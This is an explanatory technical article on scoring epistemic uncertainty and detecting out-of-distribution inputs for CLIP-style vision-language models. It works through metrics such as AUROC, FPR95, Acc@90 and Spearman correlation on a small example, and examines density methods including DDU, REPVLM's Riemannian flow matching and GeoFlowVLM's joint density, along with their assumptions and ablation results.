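# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs to vision-language models with epistemic uncertainty scores

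## What counts as out of distribution for an image-text model, and how detection is measured

A contrastive vision-language model (VLM) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that map their inputs to vectors in a shared space. Training moves an image's vector towards the vector of its caption and away from those of other captions. The best-known examples are CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and Google's SigLIP. People use them to search photo collections by description and to sort images into classes that have no labelled training examples.

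An image-text model returns a vector for any input. A photograph of a cat, a child's drawing of a cat and a screen of static each become one point, and nothing about that point indicates whether the training data held anything similar. Several research groups have tried to indicate this by adding an uncertainty score to the trained model. Some measure how densely other points surround the input's point. Others run the network repeatedly with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), approximate the range of models that would have fitted the training data about as well (a Laplace approximation), or replace the point with a probability distribution. Ideally the score is high for inputs unlike the training data, which are called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Users would also like it to be high wherever the model's answer is wrong, but a score can do one without the other.

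### Two encoders and one similarity

Radford, Kim, Hallacy and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). An image encoder maps a picture to a vector (512 entries in a small CLIP model, 1,024 in a large one), and a text encoder does the same for a sentence. Dividing each vector by its length gives an embedding of length 1, so all embeddings lie on the surface of a hypersphere, a sphere in many dimensions. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals their dot product because both have length 1. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

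Each training step computes the similarity of every image in a batch to every caption in it, then adjusts both encoders. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) explains that the numerator of the loss function aligns each image with its own caption, while the denominator separates it from the captions of the other images. CLIP was trained this way on 400 million image-caption pairs, according to *Efficient and Long-Tailed Generalization for Pre-trained Vision-Language Model* (2024). SigLIP's loss instead treats each image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question, but its embeddings work the same way after training.

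Classification then needs no further training, hence the name "zero-shot". The user lists some class names, puts each into a template such as "a photo of a [class]", and runs the sentences through the text encoder. That gives one text embedding $t_k$ per class. An image with embedding $z$ receives the class whose text lies closest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \, \langle z, t_k \rangle$$

Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, in *ViLU*, a method for predicting the mistakes of VLMs, also give the usual way to turn these similarities into probabilities. It divides them by a small constant $\tau$, the temperature, and applies a softmax:

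$$p(k \mid z) = \frac{\exp(\langle z, t_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\langle z, t_j\rangle/\tau)}$$

The softmax probability depends only on the differences between similarities, so it doesn't measure how well the image fits the classes overall. With two classes and a temperature of 0.01, a photograph with similarity 0.30 to "a photo of a cat" and 0.25 to "a photo of a dog" gets a probability of 99.3% for cat. A smudge with similarities of 0.15 and 0.10 gets the same probability.

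Researchers have tested embedding-based uncertainty scores almost entirely on dual encoders such as CLIP, rather than generative VLMs, which take an image and write an answer in words. Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching*, propose a density score called REPVLM. Their theory assumes unit-length embeddings from encoders trained with cosine similarity, and they warn against applying the results to models, including other dual encoders, whose embeddings have a different geometry.

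### Ambiguity and ignorance

Suppose someone searches a photo collection with the caption "a pet". The caption fits photographs of cats, dogs and thousands of others. If only one photograph counts as correct, the model can't reliably identify it from the caption, even with more training data. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input itself.

A model trained on hardly any sketches can be uncertain about a pencil sketch of a cat, even when the sketch is unambiguous. This uncertainty is called epistemic because it comes from what the model has learned, and training on more sketches would reduce it. Both examples come from *GeoFlowVLM* (2026), by Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues, which presents a method that produces a separate score for each kind of uncertainty.

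Ambiguity alone can account for many failures. Nautiyal and colleagues ranked 25,000 captions from the MS-COCO photo collection by their aleatoric score and measured how often CLIP put the right picture first out of 5,000. It did so for 59.8% of the most specific tenth of the captions and 30.0% of the most ambiguous tenth. There is no reason to expect a purely epistemic score to catch errors caused by ambiguity.

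Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are not always easy to separate. Heavy blur causes aleatoric uncertainty because it removes detail that no amount of training data could recover. It may also raise epistemic uncertainty, because a heavily blurred photograph looks unlike most others. A high score on a degraded image could therefore reflect either kind or both.

### Out of which distribution?

An ordinary classifier has an obvious reference distribution, the one its training data came from. If it learned from ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, then images drawn the same way are in-distribution (ID) and all other images are out-of-distribution.

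A model trained on large amounts of web data has no such clear boundary. The OpenCLIP encoders that Ju, Nautiyal and their colleagues use were trained on LAION-2B, a collection of roughly two billion web images with text, and SigLIP was trained on another web collection, WebLI. LAION-2B almost certainly includes many sketches, cartoons and satellite views, so the textbook case of a model that has seen few sketches may not apply here. Calling a sketch "out of distribution" means little without specifying which distribution it is being compared with.

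The pretraining data would be the natural reference, since epistemic uncertainty depends on what the model learned from. But that data is often private, and even when public it is too big to handle easily, so researchers fit their scores on a proxy dataset, a public set of perhaps a million captioned images. Nautiyal and colleagues acknowledge that their epistemic score therefore measures how far an input lies from the proxy, not from the data the encoder was trained on. In other experiments, researchers simply designate a benchmark as the reference.

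Whether an image counts as OOD depends on which dataset is chosen as in-distribution. Ju and colleagues use ImageNet-1K as their in-distribution set, with artistic renditions of its classes as "near" OOD images and satellite pictures as "far" OOD images. Nautiyal and colleagues instead take a million captioned web images, which they call CC1M, hold back 10,000 of them as the in-distribution set, and include ImageNet-1K among the OOD sets. The same ImageNet photograph of a tabby cat is therefore in-distribution in the first experiment but OOD in the second. Both methods come from Uppsala University, and all five people who wrote the REPVLM paper also co-wrote *GeoFlowVLM*, which has six authors, so agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

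An image can differ from the reference data through covariate shift or semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as when the input is a drawing of a goldfish and the reference data contains photographs of goldfish. Under semantic shift, the image shows something outside the label set, such as a satellite view of farmland when all the prompts name dog breeds. The arg max always returns one of the breeds, so the farmland image can't be labelled correctly and nothing is lost by rejecting it. The model may well label the goldfish drawing correctly, in which case rejecting it discards a correct answer.

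A zero-shot model's label set is only the list of prompts the user typed. If the user adds "farmland" to the list, a farmland image that was a semantic outlier becomes an ordinary input. This is one reason researchers disagree about whether renditions should count as OOD.

### The test sets

Seven collections recur in the experiments. The sizes are those that Ju and colleagues report.

| Test set | Classes | Images | Contents |
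|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 50,000 | Ordinary photographs, mostly of a single object |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | 30,000 | Renditions of ImageNet classes: paintings, cartoons, embroideries, toys |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | 50,889 | Sketches of ImageNet classes |
| ObjectNet | 313 | 50,000 | Objects in unusual poses, against unusual backgrounds, from unusual angles |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10,000 | Tiny pictures of 32 × 32 pixels |
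| Food-101 | 101 | 25,250 | Photographs of dishes, many of them easy to confuse |
| EuroSAT | 10 | 5,400 | Satellite images of land use and land cover |

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are fairly clean cases of covariate shift relative to ImageNet-1K. EuroSAT changes both the classes and the appearance of the images. CIFAR-100 images become blurry when enlarged to the encoders' input size, so a score could distinguish them by resolution alone, regardless of what they show.

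Two papers can also use the same name for different tests. Ju and colleagues list ObjectNet with all 313 classes, while Nautiyal and colleagues keep only the 113 classes shared with ImageNet-1K and draw 10,000 images from each set. The two papers' ObjectNet accuracies are not directly comparable, because choosing among 113 labels is easier than choosing among 313.

The datasets also differ in difficulty. For a small CLIP model, Lafon and colleagues report zero-shot accuracies of 78.9% on Food-101, 68.6% on CIFAR-100, 62.0% on ImageNet-1K and 35.8% on EuroSAT.

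### Four measures on ten images

The common measures AUROC and FPR95 show how well a score separates OOD images from ID images. Acc@90 and the Spearman correlation of the rejection curve are also used, to measure how well the score predicts the model's mistakes. A small invented example is enough to compute all four.

In a small example, the in-distribution set is six photographs and the OOD set is four sketches. An uncertainty score ranks all ten images from 1 (least uncertain) to 10 (most uncertain). The classifier's only mistake is to label a photograph of an Eskimo dog a Siberian husky, a confusion Lafon and colleagues use to illustrate confident errors.

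| Uncertainty | Image | Type | Zero-shot label | Accuracy on this row and all rows above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tabby cat | photograph | right | 100% |
| 2 | Eskimo dog | photograph | wrong | 50% |
| 3 | school bus | photograph | right | 67% |
| 4 | banana | photograph | right | 75% |
| 5 | teapot | photograph | right | 80% |
| 6 | tabby cat | sketch | right | 83% |
| 7 | mailbox behind a hedge | photograph | right | 86% |
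| 8 | bicycle | sketch | right | 88% |
| 9 | teapot | sketch | right | 89% |
| 10 | violin | sketch | right | 90% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD image scores as more uncertain than a random ID image. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5. Four OOD sketches and six ID photographs make 24 pairs. The sketch scores as more uncertain in every pair except the sketched cat and the half-hidden mailbox, so the AUROC is 23/24, or 0.96.

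FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD images; lower is better. With only four sketches, the threshold must catch all four, so it is 6. This also flags the mailbox, one of the six photographs, so the FPR95 is 17%. Many papers on OOD detection instead define FPR95 as the share of OOD images accepted as ID when 95% of the ID images are accepted. On the ten images that would give 25%, since one of the four sketches scores below the mailbox.

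Selective classification is a different procedure, used for finding mistakes. It discards the most uncertain images and measures accuracy on the rest. Both Uppsala papers reject 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of a test set, and plot the accuracy at each step as a rejection curve. With ten images, each step removes one, so the curve is the last column of the table read from the bottom up: 90%, 89%, 88%, 86%, 83%, 80%, 75%, 67%, 50%, 100%.

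Acc@90, the last point on the curve, is the accuracy on the 10% of images that remain after removing the most uncertain 90%. The only image left is the photograph of the tabby cat, which has the right label, so Acc@90 is 100%.

The Spearman correlation compares the order of the steps with the order of the accuracies. It is 1 if accuracy rises at every step and negative if it tends to fall. Ranked from lowest to highest, the ten accuracies have the ranks 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 10, where a perfect curve would have 1 to 10. The squared differences from the perfect order add up to 240, and the standard formula for $n = 10$ points gives

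$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 240}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{1440}{990} \approx -0.45$$

So a score with an AUROC of 0.96 ranks the model's errors backwards for most of the curve. In the table, the sketches are all unfamiliar, but the model labels them all correctly, so rejecting them first throws away correct answers. The model's only mistake is on a photograph that looks as ordinary as any in the set.

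Now suppose the Eskimo dog moves from place 2 to place 10, as the most uncertain image, and the images in places 3 to 10 shift to places 2 to 9.

| Measure | Original score | Dog moved to the top |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (sketches against photographs) | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| FPR95 | 17% | 33% |
| Acc@90 | 100% | 100% |
| Spearman correlation | −0.45 | 0.52 |

The new score detects errors perfectly, since rejecting the top-ranked image leaves only correct labels. But it is worse than before at detecting OOD inputs, because an ordinary photograph now ranks above all the sketches.

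The example also exposes a weakness of Acc@90, which does not change with the improvement because it depends only on the 10% of images left after rejection. That is one image here. In a test set of 10,000 it would be 1,000, which makes the figure much more stable, but it still ignores the rest of the curve. Acc@90 also has to be compared with the accuracy before any rejection. An Acc@90 of 90% is a good result on EuroSAT, but it would show no gain from rejection on a dataset where the model already gets 90% right.

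The Spearman correlation has the opposite defect, because it reflects the direction of each step but not its size. A curve that rises from 60% to 61% can therefore get the same perfect score of 1 as one that rises from 60% to 95%. The flawless error detector scores only 0.52, because accuracy reaches 100% at the first rejection and stays there.

Lafon and colleagues also report AUC (the same quantity as AUROC) and FPR95, but they use these metrics to compare wrong predictions with right ones, not OOD images with ID images. Measured this way, the original score on the ten images has an AUROC of 0.11, because the misclassified dog outranks only one of the nine correctly labelled images, and the altered score has an AUROC of 1.

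## The case that low embedding density shows what a model does not know

Embeddings are dense in some regions of the hypersphere and almost absent from others. A photograph of a tabby cat lands close to thousands of other cat photographs, while a screen of static may land where there are hardly any reference images. According to the density view, the model has learned little about the empty regions, so an embedding there is a sign of an unfamiliar input. In a lay summary of REPVLM, Ju and colleagues describe familiar inputs as landing in a "crowded neighborhood" and unfamiliar ones in sparse, empty regions.

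The score is the negative logarithm of the density $p$ of the reference embeddings at the point $z$:

$$U(z) = -\log p(z)$$

Halving the density adds 0.69 to the score. Much of the score's appeal is practical. It requires only the vectors that a trained model already produces, so nobody has to retrain the encoder or obtain its training data.

### Why sparse data might mean ignorance

The simplest argument comes from kernel regression, a method that predicts the output at a point $x$ by averaging the outputs of nearby training examples. If those outputs scatter with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $m$ of them has variance $\sigma^2/m$. In a neighbourhood of fixed size, $m$ is roughly proportional to $n\,p(x)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $p(x)$ is their density at $x$. So

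$$\text{variance of the estimate} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{n\,p(x)}$$

The typical error of the average is a tenth of the scatter with 100 neighbours and half the scatter with four. This error is epistemic because more examples near $x$ would reduce it. If the scatter is constant and the number of neighbours is proportional to the density $p(x)$, the logarithm of the squared error is $-\log p(x)$ plus a constant, which is the same form as the density score.

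Nautiyal and colleagues offer this as an analogy, and it is only an analogy because CLIP doesn't average neighbouring examples. A deep network may use what it learned from photographs to recognise a drawing, even if it has seen few drawings. The calculation also assumes that the outputs scatter equally everywhere.

Density had already worked as an uncertainty score for ordinary classifiers. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, argue that it behaves as epistemic uncertainty should: once an unfamiliar input joins the training set, its neighbourhood becomes denser and its score falls. Their method, DDU, fits one Gaussian distribution per class $k$ to the features (internal vectors) that a trained classifier computes for its training images. The density of a new image is the weighted sum over classes:

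$$q(z) = \sum_k q(k)\,\mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the mean and covariance of the class's features, and $q(k)$ is the share of training images in that class. *probly* (2026), which describes a toolkit of uncertainty methods, gives the negative logarithm of this density as DDU's epistemic score. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) uses the same calculation to score every pixel of an image.

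Mukhoti and colleagues tested DDU on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using photographed house numbers as the OOD images. DDU reached an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.977 for an ensemble of five separately trained networks and 0.944 for the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes. In another experiment, they trained on increasingly large portions of a set of handwritten digits. Feature density rose with the amount of data while softmax entropy stayed about the same, as one would hope if density follows epistemic uncertainty and entropy follows aleatoric uncertainty.

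But they also found that density fails with some networks. An encoder can map an unfamiliar image to the same place as familiar ones, a problem known as feature collapse. With two older network designs, images of clothing landed in regions as dense as those of the digits. To prevent this, DDU constrains the encoder during training so that distances between features stay roughly in line with distances between inputs:

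$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d(f(x_1), f(x_2)) \;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

The lower bound stops different inputs from collapsing onto one point, and the upper bound stops small changes to the input from moving the features too far. REPVLM and GeoFlowVLM work on encoders that are already trained, so they can't add these bounds. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that contrastive training on very large datasets might produce a suitable feature space without them, but they did not test this.

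DDU also differs from the methods for frozen VLMs in the data it uses to measure density. It uses the classifier's own training data, so higher density around an input means that the classifier has seen more examples like it. REPVLM and GeoFlowVLM use a proxy dataset. Adding a thousand sketches to that dataset would lower the uncertainty scores of sketches, even though the encoder would have learned nothing more about them.

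### From embedding density to epistemic uncertainty in three links

Ju and colleagues try to connect embedding density to a Bayesian definition of epistemic uncertainty. Instead of one trained encoder with parameters $\theta^*$, imagine a whole distribution of parameter settings, weighted by how plausible they are given the training data $D$. This is the posterior, $p(\theta \mid D)$. Each setting gives the input $x$ a slightly different embedding, and the epistemic uncertainty is the total variance of these embeddings:

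$$U_{\text{ep}}(x) = \operatorname{Tr}\big(\operatorname{Cov}_{p(\theta\mid D)}[f(x;\theta)]\big)$$

The trace, $\operatorname{Tr}$, is the sum of the variances of the embedding's coordinates. It is zero if all plausible encoders map the image to the same point.

Computing this for a large encoder is impractical, so Ju and colleagues replace it in three steps, which they label A1, A2 and A3. They state how strong each step is.

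A1 goes from the variance of the embedding to its sensitivity. Near $\theta^*$, the encoder is approximately linear in its parameters:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta^*) + J(x)\,(\theta - \theta^*)$$

$J(x)$ is the parameter-Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each coordinate of the embedding changes as each parameter changes. If $\Sigma_\theta$ is the covariance of the parameters under the posterior, then

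$$U_{\text{ep}}(x) \approx \operatorname{Tr}\big(J(x)\,\Sigma_\theta\,J(x)^\top\big)$$

This derivation is valid given the linear approximation. Ju and colleagues then read the formula as showing that high uncertainty goes with a large Jacobian norm $\lVert J(x) \rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. This step is less rigorous, because the relationship is only guaranteed if all parameters are equally uncertain and uncorrelated. For example, a model might have two parameters, with variances 1 and 0.01. An input with $J = (1, 0)$ has uncertainty 1. An input with $J = (0, 5)$ has a Jacobian norm five times as large, but its uncertainty is only $25 \times 0.01 = 0.25$, because the training data have determined the second parameter more precisely.

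A2 connects the Jacobian norm to the density of the training data. At the end of training, the gradient of the average loss $\ell$ is zero:

$$\int (\nabla_z \ell)^\top J(x)\, p(x)\, dx = 0$$

Inputs with a high density $p(x)$ carry more weight in this integral, which suggests that training should have made the encoder less sensitive there. But positive and negative contributions can cancel, so the condition holds only on average and does not guarantee low sensitivity at any single input. Ju and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that in practice the encoder's smoothness keeps the norm small where data are common, while nothing constrains it where data are absent.

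A simple model does the opposite. A straight line through the origin, $f(x) = \theta x$, fitted by least squares to training examples that all lie near $x = 10$, satisfies the optimality condition exactly. The Jacobian is $x$, so its norm is about 10 where all the data are and 0 at the origin, where there are none. A large encoder may well behave better than this line, but the optimality condition doesn't guarantee it. Comparing Jacobian norms on ordinary photographs and satellite images would test this, but Ju and colleagues report no such comparison.

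Assumption A3 is that the density of embeddings is proportional to the density of the inputs, $p(z) \propto p(x)$. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the smaller CLIP encoder reduces it to 512, so many different images must end up at the same or nearly the same point. Ju and colleagues call A3 an empirical assumption and note that a formal result for contrastive encoders is an open problem. They believe it because contrastive training pulls similar inputs into tight clusters, which should leave rare inputs in sparse regions. But the same training also pushes unmatched embeddings apart. If it spread all embeddings evenly over the sphere, every input would get the same density score. Real embeddings are far from evenly spread, but their density reflects both effects of training as well as the frequency of the inputs.

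The chain runs from high embedding density to high data density, then to a small Jacobian norm, and finally to low epistemic uncertainty. It would be a proof only if each link preserved the ranking of individual inputs. If the links are only tendencies, the first quantity may not predict the last. For example, two quantities that each have a correlation of 0.7 with a third can have no correlation with each other. The chain also omits the step from the encoder's own training data to the proxy dataset, although Ju and colleagues list the need for a representative proxy among their limitations. In their conclusion, they claim a "rigorous link" between density and confidence, but a few lines later they accurately describe the chain as "a motivating proxy argument, not a formal identity".

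### Simple density scores

Several methods estimate how typical an embedding is with little compute. Ju and colleagues compare REPVLM with four of them. Three of the four come from research on the geometry of embeddings and were not designed to measure uncertainty.

Conformity, from work by Levi and Gilboa, is the cosine similarity between an embedding and the mean embedding of its modality (image or text):

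$$\text{conformity}(z) = \frac{\langle z, \mu\rangle}{\lVert \mu \rVert}$$

Conformity, the cosine between an embedding and the mean reference embedding, measures density if the reference embeddings form a single round cluster on the sphere. Such a cluster is usually modeled with the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the sphere's version of a bell curve. Its log-density increases linearly with this cosine. With two clusters, conformity can be high where density is low. If half the reference images were cats and half were cars, the mean would point between the two groups, and an embedding there would get the highest conformity even if no reference image were near it.

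Whitened CLIP, which Betser, Levi and Gilboa proposed as a substitute for the likelihood of an image or caption, also uses one cluster but allows for its shape. It subtracts the mean and applies a matrix $W$ that makes the coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance 1. The score is then the negative log-likelihood under a standard Gaussian:

$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W(z-\mu)\rVert^2 + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

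A deviation of 0.1 contributes little in a direction where embeddings typically vary by 0.1, but a hundred times as much in one where they typically vary by 0.01.

A Gaussian mixture has several clusters, each with its own centre and spread, so it could represent the cats and the cars separately. DDU also uses a Gaussian mixture, but its training images have class labels, which let it fit one Gaussian per class. An image-caption dataset has no such labels, so the fitting procedure has to find the clusters without them. Both whitened CLIP and the mixture work in ordinary flat space, so they assign probability to points off the sphere, where no embedding can lie.

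The embedding norm is the length of the vector before it is normalized onto the sphere. All the other scores discard this length. Draganov and colleagues found that it carries information about the density of the training set, and Ju and colleagues use it directly as a measure of confidence. It needs no proxy dataset, so any information it carries comes from the encoder's actual training.

### Riemannian flow matching

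REPVLM estimates the density with a more flexible model, a flow, which assigns a velocity to every point of the sphere at every time $t$ from 0 to 1. Points spread evenly over the sphere at $t = 0$ move at these velocities, and if the flow is right, they have the same distribution as the reference embeddings at $t = 1$. The density at any point then follows from how much the flow has squeezed or stretched the region around it.

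The training method comes from *Flow Matching on General Geometries* (Chen and Lipman, 2023), which adapts an earlier technique for flat space to curved spaces called Riemannian manifolds. *Learning Standard Model structure from LHC data with Riemannian flow matching* (2026), an application to particle physics, lists the changes this requires. Geodesics, the shortest paths within the space, replace straight lines; on a sphere, they are arcs of great circles. Logarithm maps, which give the direction and distance from one point to another along a geodesic, replace differences between vectors, and the geometry of the space determines the lengths of velocities.

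REPVLM repeats these steps during training:

1. Draw an embedding $z_1$ from the proxy dataset.
2. Draw a starting point $z_0$ uniformly from the sphere. This takes $d$ random numbers from a normal distribution, divided by the length of the resulting vector.
3. Draw a random time $t$ and find the point that lies that far along the geodesic from $z_0$ to $z_1$. With $\theta$ as the angle between them,

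$$z_t = \frac{z_0\,\sin((1-t)\theta) + z_1\,\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}$$

4. Calculate the velocity of a point travelling along that path:

$$u_t = \frac{\theta}{\sin\theta}\big[\cos(t\theta)\,z_1 - \cos((1-t)\theta)\,z_0\big]$$

5. Adjust the network so that its predicted velocity $v_t(z_t)$ comes closer to this target, by reducing the squared error $\lVert v_t(z_t) - u_t\rVert^2$.

The network's raw output $v$ could point off the sphere, so REPVLM replaces it with $v - \langle v, z\rangle z$, which removes the component along $z$.

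On a sphere in 512 dimensions, a random starting point nearly always lies within about 5 degrees of a right angle to $z_1$, so the path is close to $\cos(\pi t/2)\,z_0 + \sin(\pi t/2)\,z_1$. The formulas break down when the two points are exactly opposite, because $\sin\theta$ is zero and no single path is the shortest. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) warns of such singularities on closed spaces like the sphere, but the problem practically never arises in so many dimensions.

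When a network trains on random pairs, many paths pass through the same region in different directions, so the network can't match them all. The prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, and Chen and Lipman show that this average velocity carries the starting distribution to the data distribution. They can therefore train on single paths without calculating the full flow. According to *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, the simple loss and the loss for the full flow have identical gradients.

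To score a new embedding, REPVLM runs the flow backwards from $t = 1$ to $t = 0$ and adds up the divergence along the way. Divergence is the rate at which the flow spreads points apart, and it is negative where they converge. With $p_0$ as the uniform starting density,

$$\log p_1(z) = \log p_0 - \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} v_t(z_t)\, dt$$

If the flow converges along a path, the integral is negative, so the density at the end of the path is higher than the uniform density $p_0$. Since $p_0$ is one divided by the surface area of the sphere, it is the same for every input and doesn't affect the ranking.

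The divergence is the trace of the matrix of derivatives of $v_t$. Computing it exactly would take one backward pass through the network for each of the 512 or 1,024 dimensions. Hutchinson's estimator replaces these with a few random probes. For a matrix $A$ and a random vector $\epsilon$ whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $\epsilon^\top A\,\epsilon$ equals the trace. With two dimensions and entries of $+1$ or $-1$, for example,

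$$\epsilon^\top \begin{pmatrix} a & b\\ c & e\end{pmatrix}\epsilon = a + e \pm (b + c)$$

The plus and minus signs are equally likely, so $b + c$ averages to zero and leaves $a + e$. On the sphere, REPVLM first removes the part of the probe that points off the surface.

Ju and colleagues call the result an exact log-density. The formula is exact for the flow the network has learned, but that flow is an approximation. The computed value also contains noise from the probes and error from using a finite number of time steps (five in their setup).

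### A density score on a circle

The unit circle ($d = 2$) has circumference $2\pi$, so the uniform density on it is $1/(2\pi)$ and $\log p_0 = -1.84$.

Suppose half of the reference embeddings lie evenly along a 36-degree arc of a circle and the other half lie evenly along the remaining 324 degrees. A flow can produce this distribution by squeezing one semicircle of starting points into the short arc and stretching the other semicircle over the rest of the circle.

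For an image that lands in the short arc, the flow shrinks 180 degrees to 36, a factor of 5, so the divergence adds up to $-\log 5 = -1.61$. If the flow shrinks the arc at a steady rate, five equal time steps contribute about $-0.32$ each. For an image that lands in the long arc, the flow stretches 180 degrees to 324, a factor of 1.8, so the divergence adds up to $\log 1.8 = 0.59$.

| Where the image lands | Integral of the divergence | Log-density | Uncertainty score |
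|---|---|---|---|
| Short, crowded arc | −1.61 | −1.84 + 1.61 = −0.23 | 0.23 |
| Long, sparse arc | 0.59 | −1.84 − 0.59 = −2.43 | 2.43 |

The scores differ by 2.20, the logarithm of 9, because the short arc is nine times as dense as the long one.

In 1,024 dimensions, the surface area of the sphere is tiny, so densities are enormous and real scores, which are their negative logarithms, are around -4,000. These scores are useful only for comparing inputs.

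### How much the sphere and the reference data matter

REPVLM uses one network for both modalities, with a label that marks each embedding as image or text. Ju and colleagues trained it on pairs from the public datasets Conceptual Captions, DataComp-1B and LAION-2B. They then varied the method's components, using Conceptual Captions as the proxy, and measured how well the score identified a small CLIP model's mistakes on ImageNet-1K.

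| What they varied | Version | Acc@90 | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Geodesic paths on the sphere | 0.733 | 0.993 |
| | Straight paths, uniform start on the sphere | 0.716 | 0.973 |
| | Straight paths, Gaussian start | 0.697 | 0.893 |
| Proxy size | 50,000 pairs | 0.733 | 0.973 |
| | 100,000 pairs | 0.733 | 0.990 |
| | 200,000 pairs | 0.735 | 0.993 |
| | 500,000 pairs | 0.734 | 0.988 |
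| | 1 million pairs | 0.738 | 0.998 |
| Time steps for scoring | 1 | 0.694 | 0.990 |
| | 2 | 0.729 | 0.993 |
| | 5 | 0.737 | 1.000 |
| | 8 | 0.735 | 0.995 |

The spherical geometry helps, though by a little less than Ju and colleagues state. They report an advantage of 3–5%, but their results show gains of 1.7 and 3.6 percentage points, or 2.4% and 5.2% in relative terms. With 5,000 images left after rejection, 1.7 points is about 85 more correct labels. This difference is several times the variation between runs, so it is probably real.

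Nautiyal and colleagues similarly compared GeoFlowVLM with a flat version, but on the aleatoric score. The flat version was clearly worse in four of eight retrieval tests and about equal in the others. Only 2% of the samples it generated lay on the sphere.

The results for proxy size don't match Ju and colleagues' description of them. They write that performance improves significantly while the proxy dataset is small and that the gains in Acc@90 level off beyond 500,000 pairs. But Acc@90 hardly moves between 50,000 and 500,000 pairs, and the only visible rise, 0.4 points, comes after that. Runs vary by 0.2 to 0.4 points, so even this rise could be chance. The Spearman correlation does improve at first, from 0.973 to 0.990. But swapping two neighbouring accuracies on a ten-point rejection curve lowers the correlation by 0.012, so the improvement amounts to one or two fewer swaps per curve.

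The method is easier to use because 50,000 captioned images are easy to find and using twenty times as many barely improves the results. But this also gives some reason to doubt that the score detects local gaps in what the model has seen. In 512 dimensions, 50,000 points can reveal the broad shape of the cloud of embeddings but very little fine detail, so the score probably depends mostly on the broad shape. Conformity's result is consistent with this, since it uses only the mean embedding and reached an Acc@90 of 0.704 on the same test. Sparse regions might still matter more for drawings or satellite images, which these experiments did not include.

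### GeoFlowVLM's joint density

A zero-shot classifier matches an image with a class name, but REPVLM treats the two separately. In the experiments on finding mistakes, its code adds the score of the image embedding $z$ to the score of the predicted class's text embedding $t$, according to Nautiyal and colleagues. The description of REPVLM itself leaves out this detail. For OOD detection, REPVLM uses only the image.

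$$U_{\text{REPVLM}} = -\log p(z) - \log p(t)$$

The text part is the same for every image given the same label. It can therefore make all "teapot" predictions more or less suspect, but it can't separate images that plausibly show a teapot from images that don't.

GeoFlowVLM learns the joint density of images and texts and scores the pair:

$$U_{\text{GeoFlowVLM}} = -\log p(z, t) = -\log p(z) - \log p(t \mid z)$$

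The last term is large when the reference data rarely pair such an image with such a text. Suppose a reference collection is half cat photographs and half dog photographs, and 98% of each have the right caption, "cat" or "dog". Using simple probabilities in place of densities, a cat photograph captioned "cat" has a joint probability of 0.49 and a score of 0.71. If the caption is "dog", the joint probability is 0.01 and the score is 4.61. The separate probabilities of the image and the caption multiply to $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ in both cases, so the two separate scores add up to 1.39 whether the caption is right or wrong.

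If both methods had learned the same image and text densities, their scores would differ by

$$U_{\text{REPVLM}} - U_{\text{GeoFlowVLM}} = \log \frac{p(t\mid z)}{p(t)}$$

This is the pair's pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely the text becomes once the image is known. It is positive for the matching cat and negative for the mismatched one.

GeoFlowVLM learns all the densities with one flow model. During training, each embedding in an image-text pair has one of three roles: the flow generates it, the network receives it as a fixed condition, or it is absent. Generating the text with the image as a condition trains the model on $p(t \mid z)$, and generating the image with the text absent trains it on $p(z)$. The other two combinations give $p(t)$ and $p(z \mid t)$. Each training pair gets one of these four combinations at random.

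Nautiyal and colleagues also checked whether these densities could come from a single joint distribution. If they do, knowing the text should, on average, raise the log-density of the image by the same amount as knowing the image raises that of the text, and neither gain can be negative. In an early version with a single network, the gains were −24.1 and −487.8 nats (units of the natural logarithm). They then split the model into one branch that learns the separate densities of image and text and another that learns only how to correct them when the other input is known. The gains became 34.5 and 35.6. A deeper single network with as many parameters as the split model still failed, with gains of −4.6 and 15.3, so the extra capacity does not explain the improvement.

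After full training with CLIP, the gains were 27 and 28 nats on held-out pairs from the reference collection, but 15 and 7 on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs. The densities therefore agree less well away from the data the model learned from, which is a drawback for a score meant to judge unfamiliar inputs.

GeoFlowVLM's image density also fits held-out reference images better than REPVLM's. With CLIP, the average negative log-density per dimension was −4.01 for GeoFlowVLM and −3.49 for REPVLM, where lower is better and a uniform density gets −2.05. Part of the gap may come from how the two methods add up the divergence. GeoFlowVLM evaluates its network 20 times per path, with shorter steps near the data, where the velocities change fastest, while REPVLM takes ten simple steps in this comparison. The better fit did not make GeoFlowVLM better at OOD detection overall.

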